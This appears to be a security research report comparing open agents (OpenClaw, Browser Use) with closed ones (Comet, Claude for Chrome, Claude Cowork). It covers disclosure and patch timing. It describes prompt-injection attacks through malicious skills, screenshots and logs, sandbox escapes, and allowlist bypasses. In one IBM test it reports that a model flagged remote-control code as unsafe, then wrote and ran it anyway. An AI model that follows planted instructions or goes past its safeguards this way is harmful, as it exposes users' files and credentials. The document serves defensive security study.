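The attack relied on the user's trust in the agent. The harness put the skill's text into the prompt without marking it as third-party text, so the model passed the installation steps on to the user as it would any other setup advice. The user then ran the harmful program themselves, so OpenClaw's command filter never checked it. Suwansathit and colleagues summarise the attack as running entirely within the model's context, but their detailed account includes this step by the user. Scanning the skill would not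 have helped much either, because the harmful code was on other sites and the Windows version was encrypted.

The Hacker News describes variations on this trick. In one, the skill sent the agent to a website for instructions. If the model followed them, the agent installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal had labelled that skill harmless. In another, the attacker posted comments on the pages of legitimate skills, telling users to run a command if the skill didn't work on their Mac.

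The security company Straiker found a skill that told agents to store the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets in plain text, buy a worthless token and send payments through the attacker's servers. The attacker promoted the skill on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, through an account that posed as an agent. The attacker had also published an apparently harmless image tool to look credible.

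Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely:

- Straiker found at least 71 among 3,505 ClawHub skills, or about 2%.
- An audit by Koi Security, which SANS Internet Storm Center includes in a list of links, has 341 malicious skills in its title.
- Oasis Security refers to more than 1,000 that researchers had found by late February.
- Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counts 179 skills that download unsigned, password-protected programs from GitHub. A password keeps a scanner from looking inside such a file, but this is a warning sign and not proof of malice.

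These figures come from companies that sell security products. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) attributes a much larger figure, 36%, to Snyk, but that is the share of skills with a prompt-injection risk, not the share written by attackers. The study of credential leaks on SkillsMP implies a lower rate, about 0.5%, but it looked only for problems with credentials.

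Even 2% is high for software that operators trust as soon as they install it. Microsoft's security researchers advised treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials, and running it only on a separate or virtual machine.

### How many servers are on the internet

Some users let their Gateway accept connections from the internet so that they can reach it from elsewhere. The project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel instead. Several companies have searched the internet for these exposed servers:

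| When | Count | Who searched, and how |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2026 | 21,639 | Censys, by the title of the dashboard page |
| First 24 hours of its scan | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard |
| February 2026 | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, as cited by CyberDesserts |
| March 31, 2026 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys's search engine |
| May 2026 | About 65,000 | Shodan, as cited by Cyera |
| May 2026 | About 180,000 | ZoomEye, as cited by Cyera |

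The often-repeated figure of 245,000 is the sum of the last two rows. Shodan and ZoomEye are search engines that scan the same internet, so many servers could appear in both. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* warns against reading the sum as a count of distinct servers for this reason. If ZoomEye had found everything that Shodan did, there would be 180,000 distinct servers.

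The number of exposed machines could be lower still, because one search engine can count a machine more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 instances SecurityScorecard found shared 28,663 internet addresses.

The counts are also a poor guide to change over time. CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with its own 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks, but the two numbers come from different scanners. The same article notes that two search methods can give counts that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day. The evidence of growth in late January is more convincing because it comes from Censys' own tracking. *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a rise from about 1,000 instances to over 21,000 in less than a week.

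### Reachable and exploitable

Censys found that most of the servers it could reach required a token. On those servers, a stranger could load the login page but couldn't use the agent without the token or a flaw that bypassed it.

Infosecurity Magazine reports SecurityScorecard's estimate that 12,812 of the 40,214 instances, about 32%, were open to attacks that run code on the machine. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the share of vulnerable deployments at 35.4%, while the magazine gives 63% for "vulnerable" in a broader sense. The magazine also says the company linked only 1,493 instances to known vulnerabilities, so its categories evidently measure different things. Neither article explains how the company decided that a server was exploitable. If it went by the version number, some of those servers might still have been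 protected, for example by a firewall rule or a setting that blocked the attack.

Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.13, attackers who could reach a server could write text into its log files without logging in. The agent sometimes reads its own logs to diagnose a problem, so the text could act as a prompt injection. Eye Security, which analysed the flaw, did not expect an instant takeover but thought planted text could influence the agent's decisions.

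Conversely, a server can be exploitable without being reachable from the internet. The dashboard flaw and ClawJacked both worked against a Gateway that accepted only local connections, because the attack came through the user's browser. None of the scans could have found those machines. The people running servers that scans can find are probably quite different from the people at risk from ClawJacked. About half of the 63,070 servers that CyberDesserts counted were rented from the cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, while ClawJacked threatened people who browse the web on the machine that runs their agent.

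### What a vendor-hosted agent avoids

An agent that runs on the vendor's servers, such as OpenAI's Operator or its dots, needs no control server on the user's machine. A malicious page has no local Gateway to connect to, and the user can't accidentally expose one to the internet. The vendor must still run its own control server, which has to be on the internet so that customers can log in. A flaw there could affect many customers at once, whereas ClawJacked required each victim to visit a page.

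Any agent that takes instructions by chat or email, including one hosted by a vendor, has to decide whether a message comes from its user. A vendor's developers could identify senders by a changeable name as easily as OpenClaw's did. They might be less likely to repeat the mistake across 15 services if one team wrote all the adapters, but outsiders can't see how a closed agent checks senders.

Add-ons also bring back much of the risk. If Claude or ChatGPT reads a malicious skill as instructions, it can misuse any account the user has connected. If the skill's scripts run in the vendor's sandbox, they can't read files on the user's laptop. But the fake finance skill's trick would still work, because the user runs the harmful program on their own machine.

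Closed agents that run partly on the user's computer, such as Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas, are closer to OpenClaw. Extensions sometimes exchange data with a helper program through a local connection, which can be insecure. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23535*, OpenClaw's Browser Relay accepted any connection from the same machine without a password. While OpenClaw's extension was active, a website could connect to the relay, steal cookies and run scripts in the user's other tabs. Browsers treat WebSockets the same way whether the receiving program is open or closed, so a proprietary helper that accepted WebSocket connections would also need to check them.

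A flaw in the OpenClaw Gateway could reach users of products built on OpenClaw, such as NemoClaw and Microsoft Scout, if the product includes the affected code and no added control blocks the attack. An operator who runs OpenClaw directly can at least choose to connect no messaging service, install no skills from ClawHub, and log in with a random token instead of a password.

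## What reviewers can learn with and without the source code

The security company depthfirst found OpenClaw's dashboard flaw by tracing data through the project's code. Mudryi and colleagues found Browser Use's password flaw by reading the code that handles passwords. Neither needed the developers' permission. Reviewers of Comet or Claude for Chrome have less to read, but they can still do more than watch the agent work.

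### The steps of a white-box review

A reviewer who has an agent's source code can work through five steps:

1. List the agent's components, including those that store data or keep logs.
2. Find where outsiders' text enters, for example through a web page or a skill, and trace it to the actions that could do harm.
3. Read the checks on each path and look for inputs that they would get wrong.
4. Confirm each suspected flaw by experiment, using invented data.
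5. Report it to the developers, with the affected version and a way to reproduce it.

In the bill-paying agent, the invoice page is an untrusted input, and the click on "Pay" is a harmful action if the wrong person caused it. The prompt, the model, the code that parses the model's answer, and perhaps a list of permitted sites stand between the two. The reviewer asks what a malicious invoice could get past each of them.

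Reviewers can find inputs that a check handles incorrectly much faster when they have the source code. Someone testing Browser Use's site list without the code might have tried hundreds of forbidden addresses before one got through. A reviewer who could read in the code that the harness cut each address at the first colon only had to think of an address with a colon in an unexpected place.

Source code can also show that a defence is missing. Mudryi and colleagues could report that Browser Use had no defence against injection apart from its site list. A black-box tester who sees an attack succeed can't tell whether the agent has no defence or has one that failed.

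### MAESTRO, a list of places to look

Mudryi and colleagues listed the components using MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a framework that divides an AI agent into seven layers. They considered older methods too focused on attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data. The table shows how they applied the layers to a browsing agent, with an example threat for each.

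| Layer | In a browsing agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The language model and any vision model | Text on a page overrides the user's instructions |
| Data operations | Page contents, screenshots, cookies | An invisible overlay makes the agent click the wrong button |
| Agent frameworks | The harness, with its prompt templates and tools | The model uses a permitted tool to do something harmful |
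| Deployment and infrastructure | Browsers, containers, network connections | A loosely configured sandbox exposes the user's files |
| Evaluation and observability | Logs and saved screenshots | A malicious page floods the logs and hides other alerts |
| Security and compliance | Stored credentials, site lists, filters | An add-on downloads the stored passwords |
| Agent ecosystem | Other agents and shared knowledge | A hijacked agent passes false information to the others |

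One attack can cross several layers. A sentence planted in a page changes what the model does. The model then calls a tool in the harness, the tool runs in a browser or container, and the logs may record all of this as normal activity. A reviewer who checked each layer separately could miss the attack.

The reviewers rated each threat by combining its likelihood with the damage it could do. They gave a low rating to an exposed port for controlling the browser remotely, although an attacker who found one could take over a live session. They gave a high rating to an agent that clicks a dead button until it uses up its quota. Both ratings make sense if exposed ports are rare and stuck agents are common. But the ratings are estimates for a typical deployment, so the low one understates the risk for someone who has exposed such a port.

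The paper lists 26 threats for the first six layers alone. The review of Browser Use confirmed two flaws. Most of the other entries are hypothetical, and a few aren't attacks, such as a model preferring one brand of laptop because of its training data. Counting them as weaknesses of Browser Use would be a mistake.

Suwansathit and colleagues made a similar list for OpenClaw, with ten places where an attacker could interact with the system. By February 2026, three of the ten had no advisories, including the connection to the model's provider and the communication between agents. By mid-April all three had some, which the researchers take as confirmation that they listed the right places. The confirmation is modest because the three account for only 6 of the 280 advisories added in between, and the same team categorized the advisories.

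### One version and one demonstration per flaw

Mudryi and colleagues reviewed Browser Use, a high-scoring agent with readable code. Choosing such an agent is a sensible way to find flaws that affect many people, but one agent doesn't represent open agents in general, and the review describes the code of only one version.

The reviewers published one demonstration of each flaw. One is enough to establish the flaw in the site list, because ordinary code gives the same answer every time it receives the same address. Prompt injection can work on one run and fail on the next, so the reviewers would have had to repeat it many times, preferably with several models and wordings, to estimate a success rate.

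Another of the paper's questions is how far existing defences reduce the success of injection under realistic conditions. The reviewers answer it with results from other people's experiments. They didn't add any of the defences to Browser Use and repeat the attack, which would have been fairly easy with the source code available.

### Comparing the code before and after a patch

A patch often reveals the flaw it fixes. A reviewer can compare the last version before the fix with the first one after it, work out which input the old code accepts and the new code refuses, and confirm the answer by running that input against the old version. This requires very little guesswork if the developers also added a test, as Browser Use's developers did with their four disguised addresses.

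Suwansathit and colleagues used such comparisons as evidence for their classification of OpenClaw's flaws. An advisory may describe a problem in a sentence or two, while the change to the code shows where the mistake was and how the developers tried to correct it. A reviewer can then search for the same mistake elsewhere. For example, several of OpenClaw's message adapters had matched senders by names that could be changed.

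The method can only start from a flaw that someone has already found. A large patch may also mix the fix with unrelated changes. Attackers can make the same comparison, so a published fix helps them attack users who haven't installed it.

### Letting a program trace the data

Data-flow analysis automates the tracing. The reviewer marks untrusted inputs as sources and dangerous operations as sinks. A program then follows each value through the code and across files, and reports any path from a source to a sink that lacks an adequate check. In OpenClaw's dashboard, the source was the Gateway address in a link, and the sink was the connection that sent the user's token. That path ran through three files, so a person reading them one at a time could easily have missed it.

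Source code analysis is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because no line of code connects the web page text that enters the model to the command that comes out. An analysis that stops at the model misses prompt injection, while one that treats all the model's output as untrusted flags every tool, because tools are built to act on that output. Reviewers must then test whether planted text can trigger each tool call and whether the harness would block it.

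The analysis also depends on which problems the reviewer sets it to detect. OpenClaw's developers intended its Telegram adapter to match usernames, so a program would flag this only if it had a rule that a username can pass from one person to another.

Tracing across components is still worthwhile, whether or not it is automated. Suwansathit and colleagues found three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, that together gave an attacker a path from a model's tool call to running code on the host machine without logging in. They attribute this to OpenClaw deciding whom to trust separately in each place, which means that fixing one place leaves the others unchanged.

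### Comet from the outside

The simplest way to study a closed agent is to attack it and see what happens. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an injection in Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, so they have some interest in the result. Chaikin put instructions on a page in a colour so faint that people would hardly notice them. When the user took a screenshot, Comet recovered the text and passed it to the model with the user's question, and the model acted on it using the browser's tools.

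Chaikin and Sahib suggest that Comet recovered the text using optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of letters into text, but say they can't tell because Comet isn't open source.

Without knowing how Comet read text in screenshots, an outsider can't tell which fix to recommend. If Comet used a separate recognition step, Perplexity could scan the recovered text for instructions before the model received it. If the model read the image directly, there would be no separate text to scan, and Perplexity would have to train the model differently or limit what it could do after reading a screenshot. An outsider can repeat the old attack after an update, but if it fails, they won't know whether Perplexity fixed the cause or blocked that particular page.

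The same researchers tested Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. It resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible ones. Fellou sent the page's contents to its model even when the user only asked it to open a website, without requesting a summary.

Black-box tests like these can establish what triggers an attack and what it can reach. Chaikin and Sahib don't report how many attempts they made on either browser, so their success rate is also unknown. They attribute the attacks to the browsers not separating the user's request from web content when building the prompt. Mudryi and colleagues gave much the same explanation for Browser Use, but they had read its prompt template.

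### Claude for Chrome, a closed agent that people can partly read

A browser extension runs on the user's computer, so its maker has to send the code there. Anthropic doesn't develop Claude for Chrome as an open-source project, but anyone who installs the extension receives its program files and can unpack and read them. They don't get the developers' discussions or history of changes, and they can't inspect the model or Anthropic's servers.

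The security company LayerX used this access in April 2026 to find a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai without checking where the script came from. Another extension can run a script on that page without special permissions, so it could give Claude instructions. In LayerX's tests, Claude shared a private file from Google Drive, sent an email and copied code from a private repository.

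Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received these messages. When version 1.0.70 came out on May 6, LayerX found that code still in place. Anthropic had instead added approval steps, which LayerX could bypass.

Manifold Security found a related problem later in May. By then, Anthropic had restricted outside scripts to starting one of nine prewritten tasks, an improvement because a malicious extension could no longer write its own tasks. But three of the nine read the user's mail, documents or calendar, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude's extension still didn't distinguish a user's click from one generated by a script. In the default mode, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in the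 default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

The flaw appears whichever Claude model the user selects, so a model that resists injection better wouldn't remove it.

Manifold followed up by comparing two versions of the closed product. It found that the relevant code in version 1.0.80 was identical to the code in 1.0.72, the version it had reported. Journalists at The Hacker News then unpacked 1.0.80, went through all 90 of its JavaScript bundles and confirmed the finding. There was no patch as of July 14.

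None of them could establish what Anthropic intended to do. The company had closed Manifold's report because an earlier report covered the same underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Yet it had marked its internal report as resolved before June 9. With an open-source project, outsiders could at least look for a proposed fix, though developers of such projects also often prepare security fixes in private.

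### Claude Cowork's sandbox

A closed vendor can explain a good deal about its product's design without making the product open source. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can run in a sandbox on the user's computer. According to Willison's (2026) summary of what Anthropic has published, Cowork uses a full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), while Claude Code, the company's programming agent, relies on lighter restrictions built around the user's own system. Anthropic has also released one of its sandbox tools as open source.

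Researchers have nonetheless found several ways around Cowork's limits. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, January 2026) reported that a malicious document could trick the agent into sending the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. This resembles the misuse of permitted tools in the bill-paying example, because Cowork presumably had to be able to reach that service. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the virtual machine. According to Willison, the company later listed the case among the risks it had missed.

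On July 1, the security company Armadin described another escape. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), one flaw let Armadin run commands with full privileges inside the sandbox and escape from it, and a second removed the sandbox's network restrictions. Anthropic said the report didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's machine. This objection has some merit, since someone who can run programs under the user's account can usually read the user's files without exploiting Cowork.

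That objection applies less well to what Accomplish AI disclosed on July 23. Its researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without a permission prompt, according to a statement quoted in Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the researchers used a Linux kernel flaw to gain full control inside the virtual machine, then reached the Mac's files through a shared connection that the virtual machine could write to. They estimate that this affected about 500,000 Mac users.

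Wynne writes that Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, describes the problem as partially mitigated.

A virtual machine is normally a stronger barrier than a container, but either one protects only what isn't shared with it. Anthropic's published design for Cowork, which uses a virtual machine, therefore isn't necessarily safer than OpenClaw's use of Docker containers. Users can look up OpenClaw's rules about shared folders in its repository, whereas Accomplish AI learned how much of the Mac was shared with Cowork by examining the running product.

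### IBM's tests of two proprietary systems

The owner of a closed agent can also let testers see the code. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research report on two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) that they carried out in 2025. They wanted to know whether proprietary agents, which usually go through stricter reviews before release, have the same weaknesses as open ones.

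One system was an assistant that helps developers fix problems in GitHub projects. A developer adds a special tag to a problem report, and the assistant copies the project, looks for the faulty code and suggests a correction. If the developer has enabled editing, it also writes the new code for the developer to approve. The harness was proprietary, but the models were open and ran on the owner's machines. The testers had the assistant's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack.

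Anyone allowed to file a problem report could attack the assistant. When a report included an error message that didn't match the project's code, the assistant often treated the report as accurate. An attacker could therefore invent an error, and the assistant would change its own copy of the code to fit and base its suggested fix on the altered copy. The attacker could also hide instructions in the report's formatting, so that the model received them but the developer who added the tag didn't see them.

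The assistant could also run commands, and it had a filter much like OpenClaw's. The filter allowed only commands on an allowlist and refused certain options. The developers had banned a file-search tool's option for starting another program, but not a similar option that asks for confirmation first. A text-editing tool on the allowlist could also start programs. The testers could use these two tools to run any command. The container could connect to the internet and to internal storage, which held copies of other customers' projects.

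The other system was a platform on which users build their own agents. It let users run Python code by design, so the testers examined what that code could reach. They found certificates and details of internal services inside the container, and no limits on outgoing connections. Files also remained from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the container, it flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

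The GitHub assistant's team explained that they had treated a developer's tag as consent to everything the agent did afterwards. They had also expected the company's existing monitoring to detect an attack, but it didn't raise an alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

These tests are the best evidence that closed development doesn't remove such flaws, but they cover only two unnamed systems, neither of which is a browsing agent. Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates and mention access to the code only for the GitHub assistant. They also examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026 to see whether agents had become more secure since 2025. They don't report a second test of either unnamed system, so the paper can't show whether those two improved.

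The team says in a footnote that having the GitHub assistant's code sped up the work but wasn't necessary. It thinks a determined attacker could have learned similar things by using the assistant. This is plausible, because the assistant posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, and attackers could practise on their own projects first. But people who have already read the code may underestimate how hard it would have been to guess what it does, and nobody repeated the test without the code.

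### Do closed agents share Browser Use's flaws?

Mudryi and colleagues had little evidence for their view that closed agents share Browser Use's design and therefore its flaws. They relied on published papers and product demonstrations, and write elsewhere that the exact architecture of closed agents "cannot be described".

By their own account, Operator and Anthropic's computer use leave reading the page to smaller, specialised models, whereas Browser Use reads, reasons and plans in a single step. Operator also differs in having a separate monitoring model.

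Later findings support a weaker version of the argument. The same general kinds of mistake do turn up in closed systems:

| Weakness | In an open agent | In a closed system |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions planted in outside text | Browser Use | Comet, Fellou, IBM's GitHub assistant |
| The command filter bans an option but misses an equivalent | OpenClaw | IBM's GitHub assistant |
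| The software trusts where a message comes from without checking who sent it | OpenClaw's Gateway | Claude for Chrome |
| The sandbox can reach too much outside itself | OpenClaw with Docker | Claude Cowork, both systems IBM tested |

A flaw found in Browser Use is a good reason to test closed agents for something similar, but no reason to assume they have it. None of these reports describes a closed agent that cut addresses off at the first colon, and Browser Use's password flaw had no direct counterpart in Operator, which left logins to the user.

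The table also can't show how common these weaknesses are. Researchers publish the attacks that work, so a closed agent that withstood a week of testing might never appear in a report. The same is true of open agents, but anyone who doubts a claim about them can check the code.

### What the code doesn't show

Reading all of the harness code doesn't show a reviewer how the model will behave. A reviewer can see that Browser Use puts a page into the prompt, but not how often a particular model will follow the page's instructions. No one could have predicted from the harness how widely success rates varied between models in BrowseSafe++. The same applies to the remote-control code in IBM's test, because both the warning and the decision to continue came from the model.

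A running agent can also differ from what its public code suggests. A company may host a modified version. Browser Use's public code and its hosted service have treated the same entry on a list of permitted sites differently, so a reviewer who had read only the code would have described the hosted service wrongly. An operator can also change OpenClaw's settings, install skills or share extra folders with its sandbox.

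IBM's testers found the leftover files and open network connections after getting inside the running containers. Reading the Python code of the platform's tools might not have revealed either, because both often depend on how the operator has configured the cloud. To check the containers and cloud configuration, reviewers of open and closed agents alike need permission to test a particular deployment.

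### Public code that nobody has read

Making code public also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Browser Use already had tens of thousands of GitHub stars when Mudryi and colleagues found a one-line error in its site list. Stars indicate interest in a project, but not how many people have read its code, let alone checked it for flaws.

OpenClaw's advisories suggest that review tends to follow popularity. The project was released in November 2025. Suwansathit and colleagues count 73 advisories from an organised audit between January 31 and February 16, then 150 in the last 12 days of February and 247 more by April 15. They connect this attention to the project's sudden fame. New code probably added some flaws during those weeks, but many others must already have been findable in the public code. A less famous agent with an equally public repository might have just as many flaws and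 no advisories.

Public records let outsiders count things that a closed vendor's customers can't. Akhond and colleagues collected 358 reports with a security label from OpenClaw's repository and judged that 180 of them described a concrete concern. Of these, 137 were closed and 43 were still open at the time of the study. The number closed may overstate the number fixed, since maintainers sometimes close a report without fixing anything.

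Reviews also go out of date quickly. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026, and the project has published many releases since.

Public material can also disappear. In a table of OpenClaw's defences, the IBM team lists formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a stated property) for six areas, including tools, the file system and authorisation. According to a note under the table, the repository with this work is no longer available and its details are unknown, though the team still names formal verification among the project's safeguards in the main text. Without the repository, nobody can check which version the proofs covered or what they assumed. For instance, a proof about a simplified model of the authorisation rules could be correct even if the code that users run contained a mistake.

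## How flaws are disclosed and how fixes reach users

A flaw endangers a user until the copy of the agent they run no longer contains it. In an open project such as OpenClaw, several things have to happen first:

1. Someone reports the flaw privately, usually through the project's GitHub page, so that attackers don't learn of it yet.
2. The maintainers decide whether the report describes a real flaw.
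3. They change the code and publish a release that includes the change.
4. They publish an advisory, and the flaw may also get a CVE.
5. The user hears of the release and installs it.

According to GCVE, a developer committed the fix for one OpenClaw flaw on March 31, 2026, and the advisory came out almost three days later, on April 2. Anyone following the public code could have studied the change before users were told why they needed it.

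Researchers often delay explaining a flaw to give users time to install the fix. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the patch for the dashboard flaw to late January and the public disclosure to February 3. Version 2026.4.22 fixed the four flaws that Cyera found, but The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) did not describe them until May. The delay helps only users who install updates without knowing what is in them.

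The vendor of a closed service handles the first two steps in much the same way, then changes its own servers. Every customer gets the fix at once, whether or not the vendor tells anyone. Claude for Chrome falls in between, because Anthropic has to publish a new version but Chrome normally updates extensions automatically.

### Time to fix and time to install

After a report, a user stays exposed for the time it takes to fix the flaw plus the time it takes to install the fix. The figures in this table are invented:

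| | Time to fix | Time to install | Total exposure after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent, slow user | 1 day | 30 days | 31 days |
| Closed service | 25 days | None | 25 days |
| Open agent, prompt user | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |

The open project fixed the flaw 24 days before the closed vendor did, but the user who was slow to install the fix was exposed for longer than the vendor's customers. Users of the open agent are exposed for less time only if they install the fix within 24 days of its release.

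Some days of exposure are also more dangerous than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an attack is 0.01% a day while the flaw is secret and 0.1% a day once the fix is public. The closed vendor's customers then face a total risk of about 0.25%, the slow user about 3%, and the prompt user 0.21%. The prompt user is exposed for about an eighth as long as the closed vendor's customers but runs nearly the same risk, because two of the prompt user's three days of exposure come after the fix is public.

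This assumes that nobody else finds the flaw while it is secret. It also leaves out the time before someone reports the flaw, which may be much longer than either delay and nobody can measure well.

Open projects have often fixed reported flaws quickly. OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, and Browser Use corrected its site list in the next version, 0.1.45. But the security company Endor Labs found seven flaws in OpenClaw in February, and when the project had patched six, Infosecurity Magazine could not establish whether anyone was still working on the seventh (*Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*).

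A first fix can also be incomplete. OpenClaw's February checks on shared sandbox folders were supposed to refuse any folder that contained a blocked one. According to The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026), Chinmohan Nayak later found that the checks tested only whether a folder was inside a blocked one. A sandbox could therefore share a blocked folder's parent, including the blocked credentials. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.6.6, more than three months after the first fix.

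### One attack with two kinds of fix

In July 2026 the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's help forum and used it to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) traces the attack to a mistake in how OpenAI's login system was set up and a flaw in an image-processing library used by Discourse, the open-source software that runs the forum. An attacker with such an account could have used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and any email, chat or code service the owner had connected, even though neither flaw was in an agent.

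Hacktron reported the attack to OpenAI on the morning of July 25. About 14 hours later OpenAI replied that it had fixed its side, and no ChatGPT user had to do anything.

Discourse had a fix ready within two days of the report. But many organisations host Discourse themselves, so the project also had to publish an advisory explaining how to rebuild each installation. Hacktron was still urging those organisations to rebuild when it published its account about two months later.

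Much other software uses the same library. Hacktron traced it to products from Slack, Meta and GitHub and to several tools for building websites. Users of each one can't install the fix until it includes the corrected library.

The two fixes also left different records. Discourse's advisory has a public identifier that companies can search for. For OpenAI's fix, Hacktron's timeline lists only a private reply and a payment. If Hacktron had not written about the flaw, customers might never have known their accounts were at risk. A silent fix protects customers just as well from then on, but they can't check whether anyone used the flaw against them earlier if they don't know about it.

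### How users hear about a fix

Many companies use scanners that look for CVEs, and these can lag well behind the release. The table shows three OpenClaw flaws:

| Flaw | First fixed version | CVE published | Approximate gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a token by timing the replies | 2026.2.12 | March 5 | 21 days | GCVE |
| Fake device tokens that got around the limit on password guesses | 2026.3.31 | April 23 | 23 days | GCVE |
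| Changing phone settings without administrator rights | 2026.3.28 | April 28 | 31 days | GCVE |

The gaps are approximate because they are calculated using version numbers as release dates. Version 2026.2.25 matched its release date to within a day, but OpenClaw has since published version 2026.7.33, which can't be a date, so the method no longer works for every release.

Some flaws had no CVE. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking* reports that the security company Socket counted more than 200 OpenClaw advisories in about three weeks. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVEs, asked to assign them to 170 advisories that had none. MITRE objected that the procedure VulnCheck used was not meant for singling out an entire supplier.

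GitHub also sends automatic alerts to developers whose projects depend on a vulnerable package, but only after its staff have reviewed the advisory. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found a median delay of 28 days between a patch and this review for advisories that reached GitHub through the US National Vulnerability Database. The delay was much shorter when the project had published the advisory on GitHub itself, as OpenClaw does.

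*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cites a count of 288,604 advisories in GitHub's database, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or about 8%. That share doesn't show how many of OpenClaw's advisories produced alerts, because the database covers a huge range of software and GitHub reviews only advisories for the package systems it supports. The alerts also go only to developers, so someone who has installed OpenClaw on a laptop to pay bills wouldn't get one.

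The project's name changes make matching even harder, since older records may list it as Clawdbot or Moltbot. Socket describes a public tracker that the security engineer Jerry Gamblin built using OpenClaw. It follows all three names and compares OpenClaw's advisories with the CVE records every hour.

### How quickly people update

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how quickly users update OpenClaw or Browser Use. SecurityScorecard estimated that about a third of exposed OpenClaw servers were open to attack, but that estimate describes a single moment, so it doesn't show how quickly users update. To measure that, researchers would have to record which version each installation runs and check again after a release. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) describes earlier work on other software that used data from people's computers to count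 the days between a patch and its installation.

OpenClaw users may be slow to install updates. The project had 106 releases in 230 days, so an operator who installed every one would update more than three times a week. Updates can also break things. OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* admits that some security changes took features away from regular users, and that the project accepted this even where a single-machine setup had been fine. An operator whose agent stopped working after one update may well put off the next.

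OpenClaw now also maintains a long-term-support release, which normally receives fixes without the newest features and should make updating less risky. Its advisories include temporary workarounds for people who can't update immediately. In July, for example, the maintainers advised limiting the affected feature to trusted operators or turning it off until the upgrade.

OpenClaw's fixes take longer to reach users of its derivatives, because each derivative's developers have to merge the fix and publish their own release. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives and found that they mostly change how OpenClaw handles security, execution and deployment. Many of OpenClaw's fixes are in the same areas, so developers may have to adapt them before merging.

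Linux distributions that repackage software face a similar task. NixOS, for example, keeps its own record of an OpenClaw flaw that let untrusted plugins load, and the record names the volunteers responsible for the NixOS package. Users who install OpenClaw from that package have to wait for the volunteers to update it as well as for OpenClaw to release a fix.

### The OpenClaw record

The 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected came in three waves:

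| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 – February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 – 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 – April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |

The second wave began while the developers were still merging patches from the first. Suwansathit and colleagues also compare the full collection with an earlier one from February:

| Where the flaw was | February | April | Share in April |
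|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing the model's choices to tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that reaches the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

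The Gateway had the most serious flaws as well as the most flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

The detailed case studies in the same paper still use many of the February numbers. For example, the 13 advisories about senders with changeable names come from the 35 message-adapter advisories counted in February. By April there were 119 message-adapter advisories, and the paper does not break down the other 84 in the same way. Thirteen is therefore a minimum and can't be used to calculate a share of the 119.

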